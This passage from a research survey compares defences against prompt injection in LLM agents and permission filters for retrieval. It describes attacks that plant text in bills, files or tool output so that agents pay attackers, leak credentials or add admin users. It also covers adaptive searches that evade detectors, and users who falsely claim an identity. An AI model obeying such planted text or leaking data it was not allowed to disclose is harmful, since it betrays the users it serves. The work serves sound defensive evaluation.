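Their designers first tested CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The figures in the CaMeL and Progent papers changed between versions, and Narisetty and colleagues do not state which versions they used.

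These results are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against an attacker who adapts. PIGuard and MELON also had perfect scores against a static attack before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Progent's designers tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules, and these succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But designers may miss attacks that an outsider would try, and Progent's designers did not run the same attacks against a guardrail.

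### AutoDojo: one attacker against ten defences

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo in June 2026 and later revised it. Its attacker plants one text for agents that serve different users and learns only how often the text worked, for example by counting payments to a false account. After each try, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the five best texts so far, analyzes why others failed, and writes a new one. The search starts from published attacks and has six rounds for each attacker goal.

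The researchers tested ten defences with five models on 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the workspace setting because its long documents often overwhelmed the agents, which completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases there.

Two of the defences are new here. "Reminder" precedes every tool result with a sentence telling the agent not to follow instructions in the result. ROPE, an enforced limit, records where each sensitive argument of a tool call came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content rather than the user.

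The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage of cases. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the other columns are for AutoDojo's adapted texts.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, static | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| Reminder | 39.3 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
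| Spotlighting | 51.7 | 46.8 | 36.2 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 | 49.4 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 26.5 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
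| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the adapted attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The attack success rate against DataFilter rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The rate against Progent stayed near 8% under both attacks, and CaMeL stopped them all. Progent's checker and CaMeL's interpreter don't have to detect that planted text is hostile, so rewording it gains the attacker little.

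DRIFT, which relies partly on models while the agent works, fell in between. Adapted texts more than doubled the success rate of attacks against it on GPT-4o-mini (from 2.6% to 6.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 3.9% to 9.0%). The rates are still low, but the increases suggest that a hybrid control keeps some of its model's weakness.

In some rows, the adapted attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to return a new text even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so the higher figure is the more realistic estimate.

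The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of defence. The adapted attack succeeded less often against an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.8%) than against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini and protected by Progent (7.7%). When the model is this resistant, an enforced limit can prevent few additional attacks by an attacker of this strength.

AutoDojo's attacker is much weaker than Nasr and colleagues'. Their search attack beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% of cases, while AutoDojo's succeeded in 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doubling AutoDojo's attack rounds to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving it the detector's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%, because it began writing texts that passed the detector but no longer worked on the agent. So the table understates what a determined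 attacker could do, at least against the guardrails.

AutoDojo may understate the danger to the enforced limits too, because it rewrites the planted text but keeps the attacker's goal fixed. An attacker facing Progent would do better to change the goal to something the rules already allow, such as a misleading reply to the right person. Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model in the supporting role but measured them with GPT-4o in that role, so they describe the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

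Four of the six researchers who wrote AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so ROPE's good results are worth checking independently. Other groups developed CaMeL and Progent, and the gap between these two and the detectors on GPT-4o-mini is too large to be due to chance. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences, such as the one between Progent and DRIFT.

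### What the protection cost

AutoDojo measures clean utility on 57 user tasks, so each task counts for 1.75 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini completed 38 tasks without a defence, 36 with Progent and 15 with CaMeL.

Across the five models, Progent reduced clean utility by 4 to 11 points. ROPE's largest reduction was 16 points, on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. PIGuard reduced clean utility by 23 to 44 points because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's score but lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by 30 points. DataFilter never reduced clean utility by more than about 5 points, but it let through more attacks than PIGuard on most models.

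CaMeL stopped the most attacks overall but reduced task completion by 25 to 51 points, much more than the 7 points its designers reported. They used a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and that model may have written better programs. But model strength can't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks without a defence and lost the most when CaMeL was added.

AutoDojo also put CaMeL at a disadvantage by leaving out the workspace setting. A fixed plan works poorly for the 20 AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-dependent. Only two of those are workspace tasks, so removing that setting raises their share of all tasks from 21% to 32%. A company whose requests resemble the workspace tasks might lose less utility with CaMeL than AutoDojo suggests.

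On Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 1.8% to 0.5%, but clean utility fell from 70% to 40%. Few companies would accept that loss of utility for routine work. CaMeL could still make sense for an agent that handles payments, where one successful attack might cost more than many failed tasks.

### When the user leaves the decision to a document

Ma and colleagues also divided the user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content:

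- *fully specified*: the request states the action and its details, as when Nadia asks the assistant to tell Tom that Monday's meeting will start at ten;
- *details open*: the request states the action but the agent has to find some details, as when Nadia asks it to message anyone whose Harbour work is late;
- *action open*: the request leaves the action itself to outside content, as when Nadia asks it to do whatever Alice's email requires.

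The table gives the success rate of AutoDojo's adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini for each kind of request, in per cent.

| Defence | Action open | Details open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| PIGuard | 54.2 | 31.1 | 17.3 |
| DataFilter | 54.2 | 38.2 | 20.5 |
| Protect AI | 45.8 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Progent | 8.3 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| DRIFT | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| ROPE | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

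The guardrails failed most often when the user let retrieved content determine what the agent should do. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill or do what an email requires, the attacker doesn't have to write anything that looks like an instruction to a machine. In one of AutoDojo's banking cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker has put false payment details. PIGuard removed the static version of the attack, along with nearly everything else in the bill. The adapted version looked like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard passed it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

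Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not share this weakness on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues say this is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data when a request doesn't name an action. This blocks the attacker's action, but it would also block any action the user wanted. The researchers do not report clean utility for each kind of request, so it is unclear how much of this safety comes from the agent being unable to do the user's task.

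The results for action-open requests also rest on only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 cases (20.8%). The sample is too small to establish that Progent protects action-open requests well, but the contrast with the guardrails on GPT-4o-mini is still marked.

### AgentDyn: safe agents that finish little

Few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan partway through. Hao Li and colleagues designed the 2026 benchmark AgentDyn to test defences in more open-ended settings. It has 60 user tasks in GitHub, online shopping and everyday life. The user leaves the action open in 12 of them, compared with 4 of the 57 tasks that AutoDojo took from AgentDojo.

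Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's attacker on AgentDyn with two models. These are the results in per cent.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Clean utility, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean utility, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Reminder | 51.1 | 40.0 | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| PIGuard | 14.8 | 25.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Protect AI | 19.1 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
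| DataFilter | 36.6 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| Progent | 12.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 7.7 | 18.3 | 5.9 | 18.3 |
| ROPE | 2.9 | 43.3 | 0.7 | 25.0 |

On AgentDojo, Progent had reduced task completion less than most other defences, but on AgentDyn it cut the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 28 to 4. AgentDyn has only 12 open requests, so they cannot account for all 24 lost tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDyn found that the defences it tested assigned the wrong policies and blocked too much.

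CaMeL is missing from the table because it needs detailed policies for each setting, which Ma and colleagues did not write. Li and colleagues had tested it on AgentDyn and found that, with every model they tried, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed no tasks.

Guardrails also blocked too much. With Protect AI, both models completed only one task out of 60. ROPE kept most of the agents' utility and let through the fewest attacks, which suggests that checking where sensitive arguments come from may suit open-ended work better than predicting which calls to permit. But three of AgentDyn's developers also worked on ROPE, and these results include no independent test of whether it does as well on tasks its developers did not choose.

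### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that Progent's designers had not used. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings with every attacker goal in the same setting, giving 160 cases. They ran each case three times under each condition.

The researchers first used AgentDojo's standard attack. They then wrote another by hand, aimed at getting the model that updates Progent's rules to grant the permission the attack needed. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

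| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, handmade attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the handmade attack did not raise it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that this attack may have been too gentle. It was written to look harmless to the model that updates the rules, which probably made it less persuasive to the agent. They also used a single template and did not revise it after failures, so their attacker adapted much less than AutoDojo's.

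The undefended agent also resisted every attack in the workspace tasks, so the result there isn't evidence of whether Progent works. In a case the researchers examined, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Most of these tasks only required the agent to look something up, and a small model seems less likely to switch from answering a question to taking an unrelated action.

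Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Utility did not change in the banking setting, but it fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack. The protected agent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. Part of the reason may be that the same small model had to write the rules, while Progent's designers used GPT-4o to write them.

The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same 160 cases, so they show only that the result is stable for those cases. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same approach. The authors present the result as preliminary. It is mainly useful as a small check that Progent's rules can still block attacks when a weak model writes them.

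### INFUSE: a contrary result

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work in a computer's command line. The 40 tasks include repairing software, organising files and writing documentation. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads during the task, such as a file, a file name or a program's output. The 56 attacks have goals such as stealing login details or adding a user with full administrative rights.

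Across 19 undefended models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a model judged them, and in 15.4% according to fixed checks. To compare defences, the researchers then chose 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been most vulnerable. On this subset, attacks against five undefended models succeeded at an average rate of 58.2%.

The best defence was a pair of prompts. One puts the user's request in brackets and tells the agent to follow nothing else, and the other repeats this rule after every result the agent reads. Together they reduced the attack success rate to 14.3%. Markers around untrusted text reduced it to 25.7%, while two general-purpose safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, left it at about 44%.

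The prompts' effect on ordinary work varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate was 42 percentage points higher with them than without, but Gemma 3 12B's was 17 points lower. The comparison is also slightly uneven because four of the five models were tested with the prompts on only seven of the ten tasks, though this is unlikely to explain a drop of 44 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted CaMeL and Progent to the command line and ran them on 200 cases per model. The table shows the judge's scores as percentages.

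| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL-style | Attack success, adapted Progent | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL-style | Utility, adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
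| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither system measurably reduced attack success for any model. The only clear change was an increase in Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, from 6.5% to 27.1%, with the adapted Progent. Meta-SecAlign training did reduce attack success, from 25.8% to 11.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, on 400 cases.

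Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of AutoDojo's. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced attack success by a factor of nearly seven in AutoDojo but hardly at all in INFUSE.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

The agent in INFUSE has one tool, which runs a Bash command. Bash is a command-line language, and a single command can read a file, change it and send it to another computer. A rule for this tool therefore has to depend on what the command will do, which is harder to determine than the recipient of an email.

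Some of the attacks would also get past a control that interpreted the command perfectly. One attack aims to lower the version number in a project's settings, and another to switch on a debugging option. A programmer's agent must be able to edit such files, so a rule about which files it may change would allow both. Like the *leaking reply*, these attacks misuse a permitted action. The command line is therefore difficult to secure with minimal tool privileges, and companies that let agents run commands will face the same problem.

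The adapted systems were also much simpler than the originals. Nguyen and colleagues kept only one part of CaMeL, a fixed policy that checks where a command would send or write data. The agent's main model still read the planted instructions and chose each command, which the original CaMeL is designed to prevent. They acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to these adaptations. A faithful version might have stopped more attacks, but it would have worked poorly on tasks such as repairing software, where each step depends on earlier results.

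The adapted version of Progent dropped rules that name a tool's arguments and added a parser that breaks commands into parts. It clearly blocked a lot, since utility fell by about two-thirds or more for three of the four models with utility scores. Oddly, this blocking made no difference to the attacks.

The scoring may explain this. The INFUSE judge reads a record of what the agent reasoned and tried to do, and counts a run as compromised if the agent adopts the attacker's goal. Under the human annotators' instructions, which mirror the judge's, failed attempts also count. If the agent tries to upload a password and Progent blocks the command, the judge could therefore record a successful attack. This measure would fully count the benefit of prompts and training, which change what a model tries to do, but could miss most of the benefit of enforced limits, which don't.

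Nguyen and colleagues report only the judge's scores for CaMeL, Progent and Meta-SecAlign. Across the whole benchmark, fixed checks found no evidence of the attacker's goal in about 39% of the runs that the judge labeled compromised. Fixed-check scores for the adapted Progent would show whether it prevented harm or only interfered with legitimate tasks. Without those scores, the table is weak evidence that enforced limits don't work.

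The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain. The researchers warn that its low score on the main benchmark came from runs that hit a spending limit before they finished, and the same limit may have affected the undefended baseline here. The agent might also have tried other routes when its commands were blocked. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The protective prompts in INFUSE faced an easier test than the guardrails in AutoDojo, because INFUSE used attacks written in advance and did not revise them in response to the prompts. AutoDojo's "reminder" is a weaker version of the same idea, and 40.4% of adapted attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini. Prompt sandwiching and Meta-SecAlign also did badly against Nasr and colleagues' search attack. INFUSE is good evidence that prompts and training stop many fixed attacks with little downside, but not that they would stop an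 attacker who keeps trying.

### Moving the attacks to other agent software

If the single Bash tool caused the problem, agents with separate tools for separate jobs might resist attacks better. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents with more structured tools. Only 102 of 456 attempts (22.4%) succeeded again.

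The researchers don't report rerunning the same cases in Mini-SWE-Agent, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded there again. Some of the original successes were probably luck, and others may have been mistakes by the judge, which gave a different verdict on about 10% of runs when it scored them twice. Both would lower the success rate on a repeat even if the software made no difference.

INFUSE's 22.4% is well below the repeat rate of at least half that Dziemian and colleagues found for Claude and GPT models, so the change of software probably mattered, although the attacks and models also differ. It is unclear from this comparison what helped, because Claude Code and Codex CLI have their own standing instructions as well as different tools. The researchers did not add Progent or CaMeL to either program, so they did not test whether structured tools make enforced limits more effective.

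### Separating what the model refused from what the software blocked

A more informative score would record what stopped each attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded this for 900 attacks in which an outside agent with a valid login sent the target a harmful task. The targets combined five models with three kinds of agent software: Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
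|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part and then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went ahead, but the software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The models stopped far more attacks than the software did, partly because the attacks reached them first. Once a model had fully complied with an attack, the software blocked it only about a quarter of the time (82 of 325). The overall attack success rate of 27% doesn't show either result, and counting every attempt as a success would leave out the attacks that the software blocked.

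The software also affected how often the models refused. Hermes labels messages from other agents as coming from an untrusted sender, while Claude Code adds no such label. Models refused 69% of attacks in Hermes and 46% in Claude Code. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time in Hermes and 45% in Claude Code. Han reports that adding labels in separate experiments also improved recognition markedly. Like other markers, the label's protection depends on how well the model responds to it.

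Han chose attacks that would produce a mix of outcomes, so these percentages don't describe typical attacks. A model also sorted the results, and people checked doubtful cases. But the same four categories would be useful in a repeat of INFUSE.

### Which results can be compared

The table below lists the main results, with the undefended figure first in each pair. Rows with the same letter used the same model or group of models and the same kind of task, so readers can compare them if the attack is also the same. Differences between rows with different letters may come from the model, the tasks or the scoring.

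| Group | Test | Defence | Attack | Attack success, % | Utility, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AgentDojo, CaMeL's designers, o3 | CaMeL | static | not given → 0 | 84 → 77, under attack |
| B | AgentDojo, Progent's designers | Progent | static | 39.9 → 1.0 | not given |
| C | AutoDojo on AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard | adaptive | 52.4 → 28.0 | 66.7 → 43.9 |
| C | same | DataFilter | adaptive | 52.4 → 33.4 | 66.7 → 64.9 |
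| C | same | Progent | adaptive | 52.4 → 7.7 | 66.7 → 63.2 |
| C | same | DRIFT | adaptive | 52.4 → 6.4 | 66.7 → 49.1 |
| C | same | CaMeL | adaptive | 52.4 → 0.0 | 66.7 → 26.3 |
| C | same | ROPE | adaptive | 52.4 → 4.4 | 66.7 → 59.6 |
| D | AutoDojo on AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard | adaptive | 59.1 → 14.8 | 46.7 → 25.0 |
| D | same | Progent | adaptive | 59.1 → 12.7 | 46.7 → 6.7 |
| D | same | ROPE | adaptive | 59.1 → 2.9 | 46.7 → 43.3 |
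| E | AgentDojo sample, Qwen2.5-7B | Progent | static | 25.8 → 4.2 | 45.2 → 27.1, under attack |
| E | same | Progent | handmade for Progent | not tested → 2.6 | not tested → 25.8, under attack |
| F | INFUSE, vulnerable subset, five models | protective prompts | static | 58.2 → 14.3 | from 17 points lower to 42 higher |
| F | same | Llama Guard | static | 58.2 → 44.0 | not given |
| G | INFUSE, 200 cases, GPT-4o-mini | adapted Progent | static | 46.5 → 43.0 | 54.0 → 17.0 |
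| G | same | CaMeL-style policy | static | 46.5 → 43.0 | 54.0 → 31.5 |
| H | INFUSE, 400 cases, Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | static | 29.6 → 7.8 | not given |

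## Tests of per-user permissions on retrieval

AgentDojo's scores don't cover *unauthorised retrieval*, such as Nadia's assistant giving her a colleague's pay review. Architectural controls show a clearer advantage in tests of this threat than in the injection tests. Ordinary software can keep a forbidden passage out of the model's input, provided the passage carries the right permission label. Models that receive the passage along with the rules for disclosing it often reveal it.

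### How a search applies permissions

A company's file system keeps an access list for each document, naming the people and groups who may open it, but a search index ranks passages by relevance alone. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, close this gap in two steps. Software copies the permissions into the index when a document arrives, so that every passage cut from the document carries the same label. Each search then returns only the set

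{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where D is everything in the index, q is the query, θ is the lowest relevance worth returning, and P(u, d) is the access policy's decision for user u and passage d.

The software can apply the user's permissions during the search, or it can search everything and then remove forbidden passages. In many systems, a programmer has to write the filter into each query and may forget it. Row-level security avoids this risk because an administrator attaches the rule to a database table, and the database applies it to every query on that table.

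A company can also keep a separate index for each group of users. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in agents' connections to tools, reports that Amazon's guidance for systems shared by several customers recommends either separate indexes or a filter on each customer's section of a common index. Separate indexes suit groups that share no documents, but they would work badly inside Nadia's company, where people belong to overlapping projects and each combination of permissions would need its own index.

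All of these designs depend on knowing who u is. If the assistant searches under a service account that can open everything, P approves every passage. Arceo and Narsing's software instead takes the user's identity from the company's login system and translates it into attributes such as team and project. It permits access only if the user owns the document or has matching attributes. Arceo and Narsing also run the agent's loop on the company's server, because a user could alter a program on their own computer to skip the check.

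### Too few results, or a leak

Suppose Nadia asks when Harbour's equipment will arrive, and the software gives the model up to five passages. These are the ten most relevant passages in the index:

| Rank | Passage | May Nadia open it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board paper on delays | no |
| 2 | Harbour schedule, March | yes |
| 3 | Legal advice on late delivery | no |
| 4 | Finance forecast | no |
| 5 | HR note on staffing | no |
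| 6 | Harbour minutes, April | yes |
| 7 | Email from the supplier | yes |
| 8 | Audit report | no |
| 9 | Site plan | yes |
| 10 | Equipment list | yes |

Filtering during the search returns passages 2, 6, 7, 9 and 10. If the software instead fetches the top five passages and then filters them, only passage 2, the March schedule, remains. If the April minutes changed the delivery date, the assistant will give Nadia the old date. Her answer is then wrong, although the model received only passages she is allowed to open.

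More generally, suppose that Nadia may open a share p of the passages that match her query, and that this share doesn't depend on rank. If the software fetches k passages and then filters them, it keeps kp on average, and it keeps none with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each fetched passage has a 10% chance of being one the user may read (p = 0.1) and the system fetches five (k = 5), filtering after the search leaves the model with no passages about 59% of the time. Fetching 50 raises the average left after filtering to five, but the model still gets fewer than five about 43% of the time. Arceo and Narsing find that filtering after the search is secure but gives increasingly incomplete results as the index grows, so they recommend databases that can filter during the search.

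Late filtering leaks text if a model reads the passages before the software checks them, for example to rank or summarise them for another agent. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites Rohith Namboothiri's argument that authorisation must therefore come before any learned component. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, quotes his finding that fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. This figure probably counts text exposed before the check, whereas Arceo and Narsing are concerned with text that gets past it.

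*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that users who can send many detailed queries may be able to reconstruct hidden records from side effects of the search, even if no model reads those records.

### Asking a model to apply the rules

A company could instead give the model everything and tell it what each user may know. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested this with invented staff records. Under its rules, employees may see all their own data, but may see someone else's only if they work in HR or supervise that person. Each prompt contained a question, the rules and the records of six employees, including the one the question was about. The model had to reply with the requested fact or a fixed refusal.

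The researchers asked seven models three sets of 3,500 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The last column covers users who tried to exploit the prompt's format, for instance by claiming to be someone else.

| Model | Authorised requests | Requests from supervisors | Unauthorised requests | Lying users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 44.5 |
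| GPT-4o mini | 57.3 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 97.5 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 94.6 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 13.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.3 | 66.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48.1 | 82.3 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

Some incorrect responses to unauthorised requests were invented or badly formatted rather than leaks. But Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 made such errors in only about 0.2% of all responses, so nearly all their failures on unauthorised requests must have been disclosures. Grok-2 therefore disclosed data in about a third of unauthorised requests, and Llama 3.3 in about three-quarters. Grok-2 wrongly refused at most 4.5% of authorised requests, and Llama 3.3 at most 2.5%. Llama 3.3 looks helpful mainly because it answered most requests, authorised or not. By contrast, more than a third of GPT-4o mini's responses were invented or badly formatted.

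Lying about identity can work against a model because the model may accept what a user types as evidence of who they are. A filter that takes the user's identity from their login would return the same passages whoever they claimed to be.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested more complicated rules in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They adapted 233 databases from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions for models to translate into SQL. Each database had four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. The model received a question, the database's structure and the access policy, and had to write the query or refuse.

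The researchers compared three approaches: letting one model decide alone, having a second model check the first one's query, and fine-tuning a model on examples of correct decisions. The next table shows results on BIRD for policies averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. Each cell gives the percentage of forbidden requests the system allowed, then the percentage of permitted requests it refused.

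| Approach | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 12.8 / 8.2 | 22.8 / 11.8 | 19.2 / 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, checked by a second copy | 5.5 / 5.0 | 17.3 / 5.7 | 33.0 / 2.6 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 8.0 / unclear | 20.0 / unclear | 40.0 / unclear |

The refusal rates here are calculated from the paper's recall scores, which Klisura and colleagues label as scores for refusals. If that label were right, the checked system would have allowed only 2.6% of forbidden requests under long policies, not the 33.0% they report. The GPT-4o-mini figures are consistent if the scores are for permissions instead. The fine-tuned model's scores are inconsistent under either interpretation.

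Checking helped with short policies, but with long ones the system still allowed a third of the forbidden requests. Fine-tuning didn't transfer well to new databases. Mistral 7B, trained on Spider, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93 on new Spider questions but only 0.66 on BIRD. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but then produced the forbidden query.

The researchers used an ordinary program to determine the correct decisions by comparing the tables and columns in each query with the policy. A company could run the same kind of program on the model's query, or let the database enforce the policy. When rules are this precise, having a model make the decision adds errors for no benefit.

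Klisura and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a benchmark in which a model reads an employee's permissions and decides whether to grant a request fully, partly or not at all. On the medium and hard questions, the model alone correctly identified none of the requests that deserved full access, giving it an F1 score of zero for that category. When a second copy of the model checked the decision, the average F1 score across the three decisions rose from 0.29 to 0.38 on easy questions and from 0.20 to 0.25 on hard ones. These scores don't distinguish granting too much access from granting too little.

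ARBITER, a filter that uses AI to apply role-based permissions, did better. Liu and colleagues report that it was right on 85% of 389 queries, with an F1 score of 0.89. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same study. They also cite a learned confidentiality filter whose recall fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about, which employees often leave out of ordinary questions.

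The models tested in *ACCESS DENIED INC* and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are probably better. But even GPT-6 Astra misdirected data at a rate of about 4% in OpenAI's difficult office tasks, which would be a poor error rate for a rule that a database can apply exactly.

### Tests of enforced filters

Arceo and Narsing report that searches without a permission filter returned another customer's data in 98–100% of their probes, and that their filter eliminated these leaks with negligible delay. The probes were designed to find such leaks, so ordinary questions would presumably expose less. A working filter should eliminate the leaks, so that result is expected. They tested their own design and assumed that the login system identifies each user correctly and that documents have the right owners.

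In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) compared two designs for a shared search system with 20 customers and 50,000 documents. In the first, the software searches one table, looks up permissions in another and combines the results. In the second, a single database query does all three steps. In 1,000 queries, the first design leaked another customer's data twice (0.2%) and the second never did. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that row-level security stops leaks completely.

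The study is weak evidence. Budigi and Sirigiri produced the two leaks by simulating programming errors in the first design's filter, and they don't say how often they made the filter fail. The 0.2% leak rate therefore depends on their simulation and is not an estimate of how often real companies leak data. The sample is also too small to establish much, because a system with a true leak rate of 0.2% would have about a 14% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries.

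The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print uses ordinary conditions to restrict the results to one customer and to documents the user may open, so it doesn't demonstrate row-level security either. A programmer could leave those conditions out, despite their claim that nobody can forget the filter in this design. A row-level rule attached to the table would prevent that mistake.

The study included no language model or attacker. Budigi and Sirigiri ran both designs in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, so they didn't test the specialised search products they criticise. They also didn't test wrong labels or measure whether the filtered searches found all the relevant documents. They did show that filtering doesn't have to slow a search, since the median time for queries restricted by customer and category fell from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

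Liu and colleagues' own experiment is more informative about wrong labels. In a small retrieval system with 192 documents, they measured how often models copied long passages from protected ones. Without controls, models did so in 64–89% of cases under ordinary searches. A filter applied before retrieval blocked unauthorised documents when every label was present. When they removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open, copying returned in 9.4–12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would have prevented this, but users would have lost access to some files they were allowed to see.

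They also tested an ordinary program that checked the answer instead of the search results. It removed short runs of text that matched a protected source, which eliminated long verbatim copying. An attacker who could ask three questions and adapt each to the previous answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, up from 3.3% after a single question. The model had read the documents and could state their contents in other words, so a filter that matches wording does little to protect the facts, even when it runs outside the model.

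In Liu and colleagues' survey, 96% of the 26 studies of access filters reported an improvement. But developers nearly always test their own defences. Of all 118 studies in the survey, only 16 considered an authorised user as the attacker, and only 11 let an attacker adapt over several queries. The case for enforced filters depends more on how they work than on these results.

### What a correct filter misses

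A search filter reproduces the company's permissions, including any mistakes in them, so it can't correct an access list that is too broad. If someone shares the pay file with all staff, the assistant may return it to Nadia when she asks an innocent question about salaries. She could already open the file, but she probably wouldn't have found it without the assistant.

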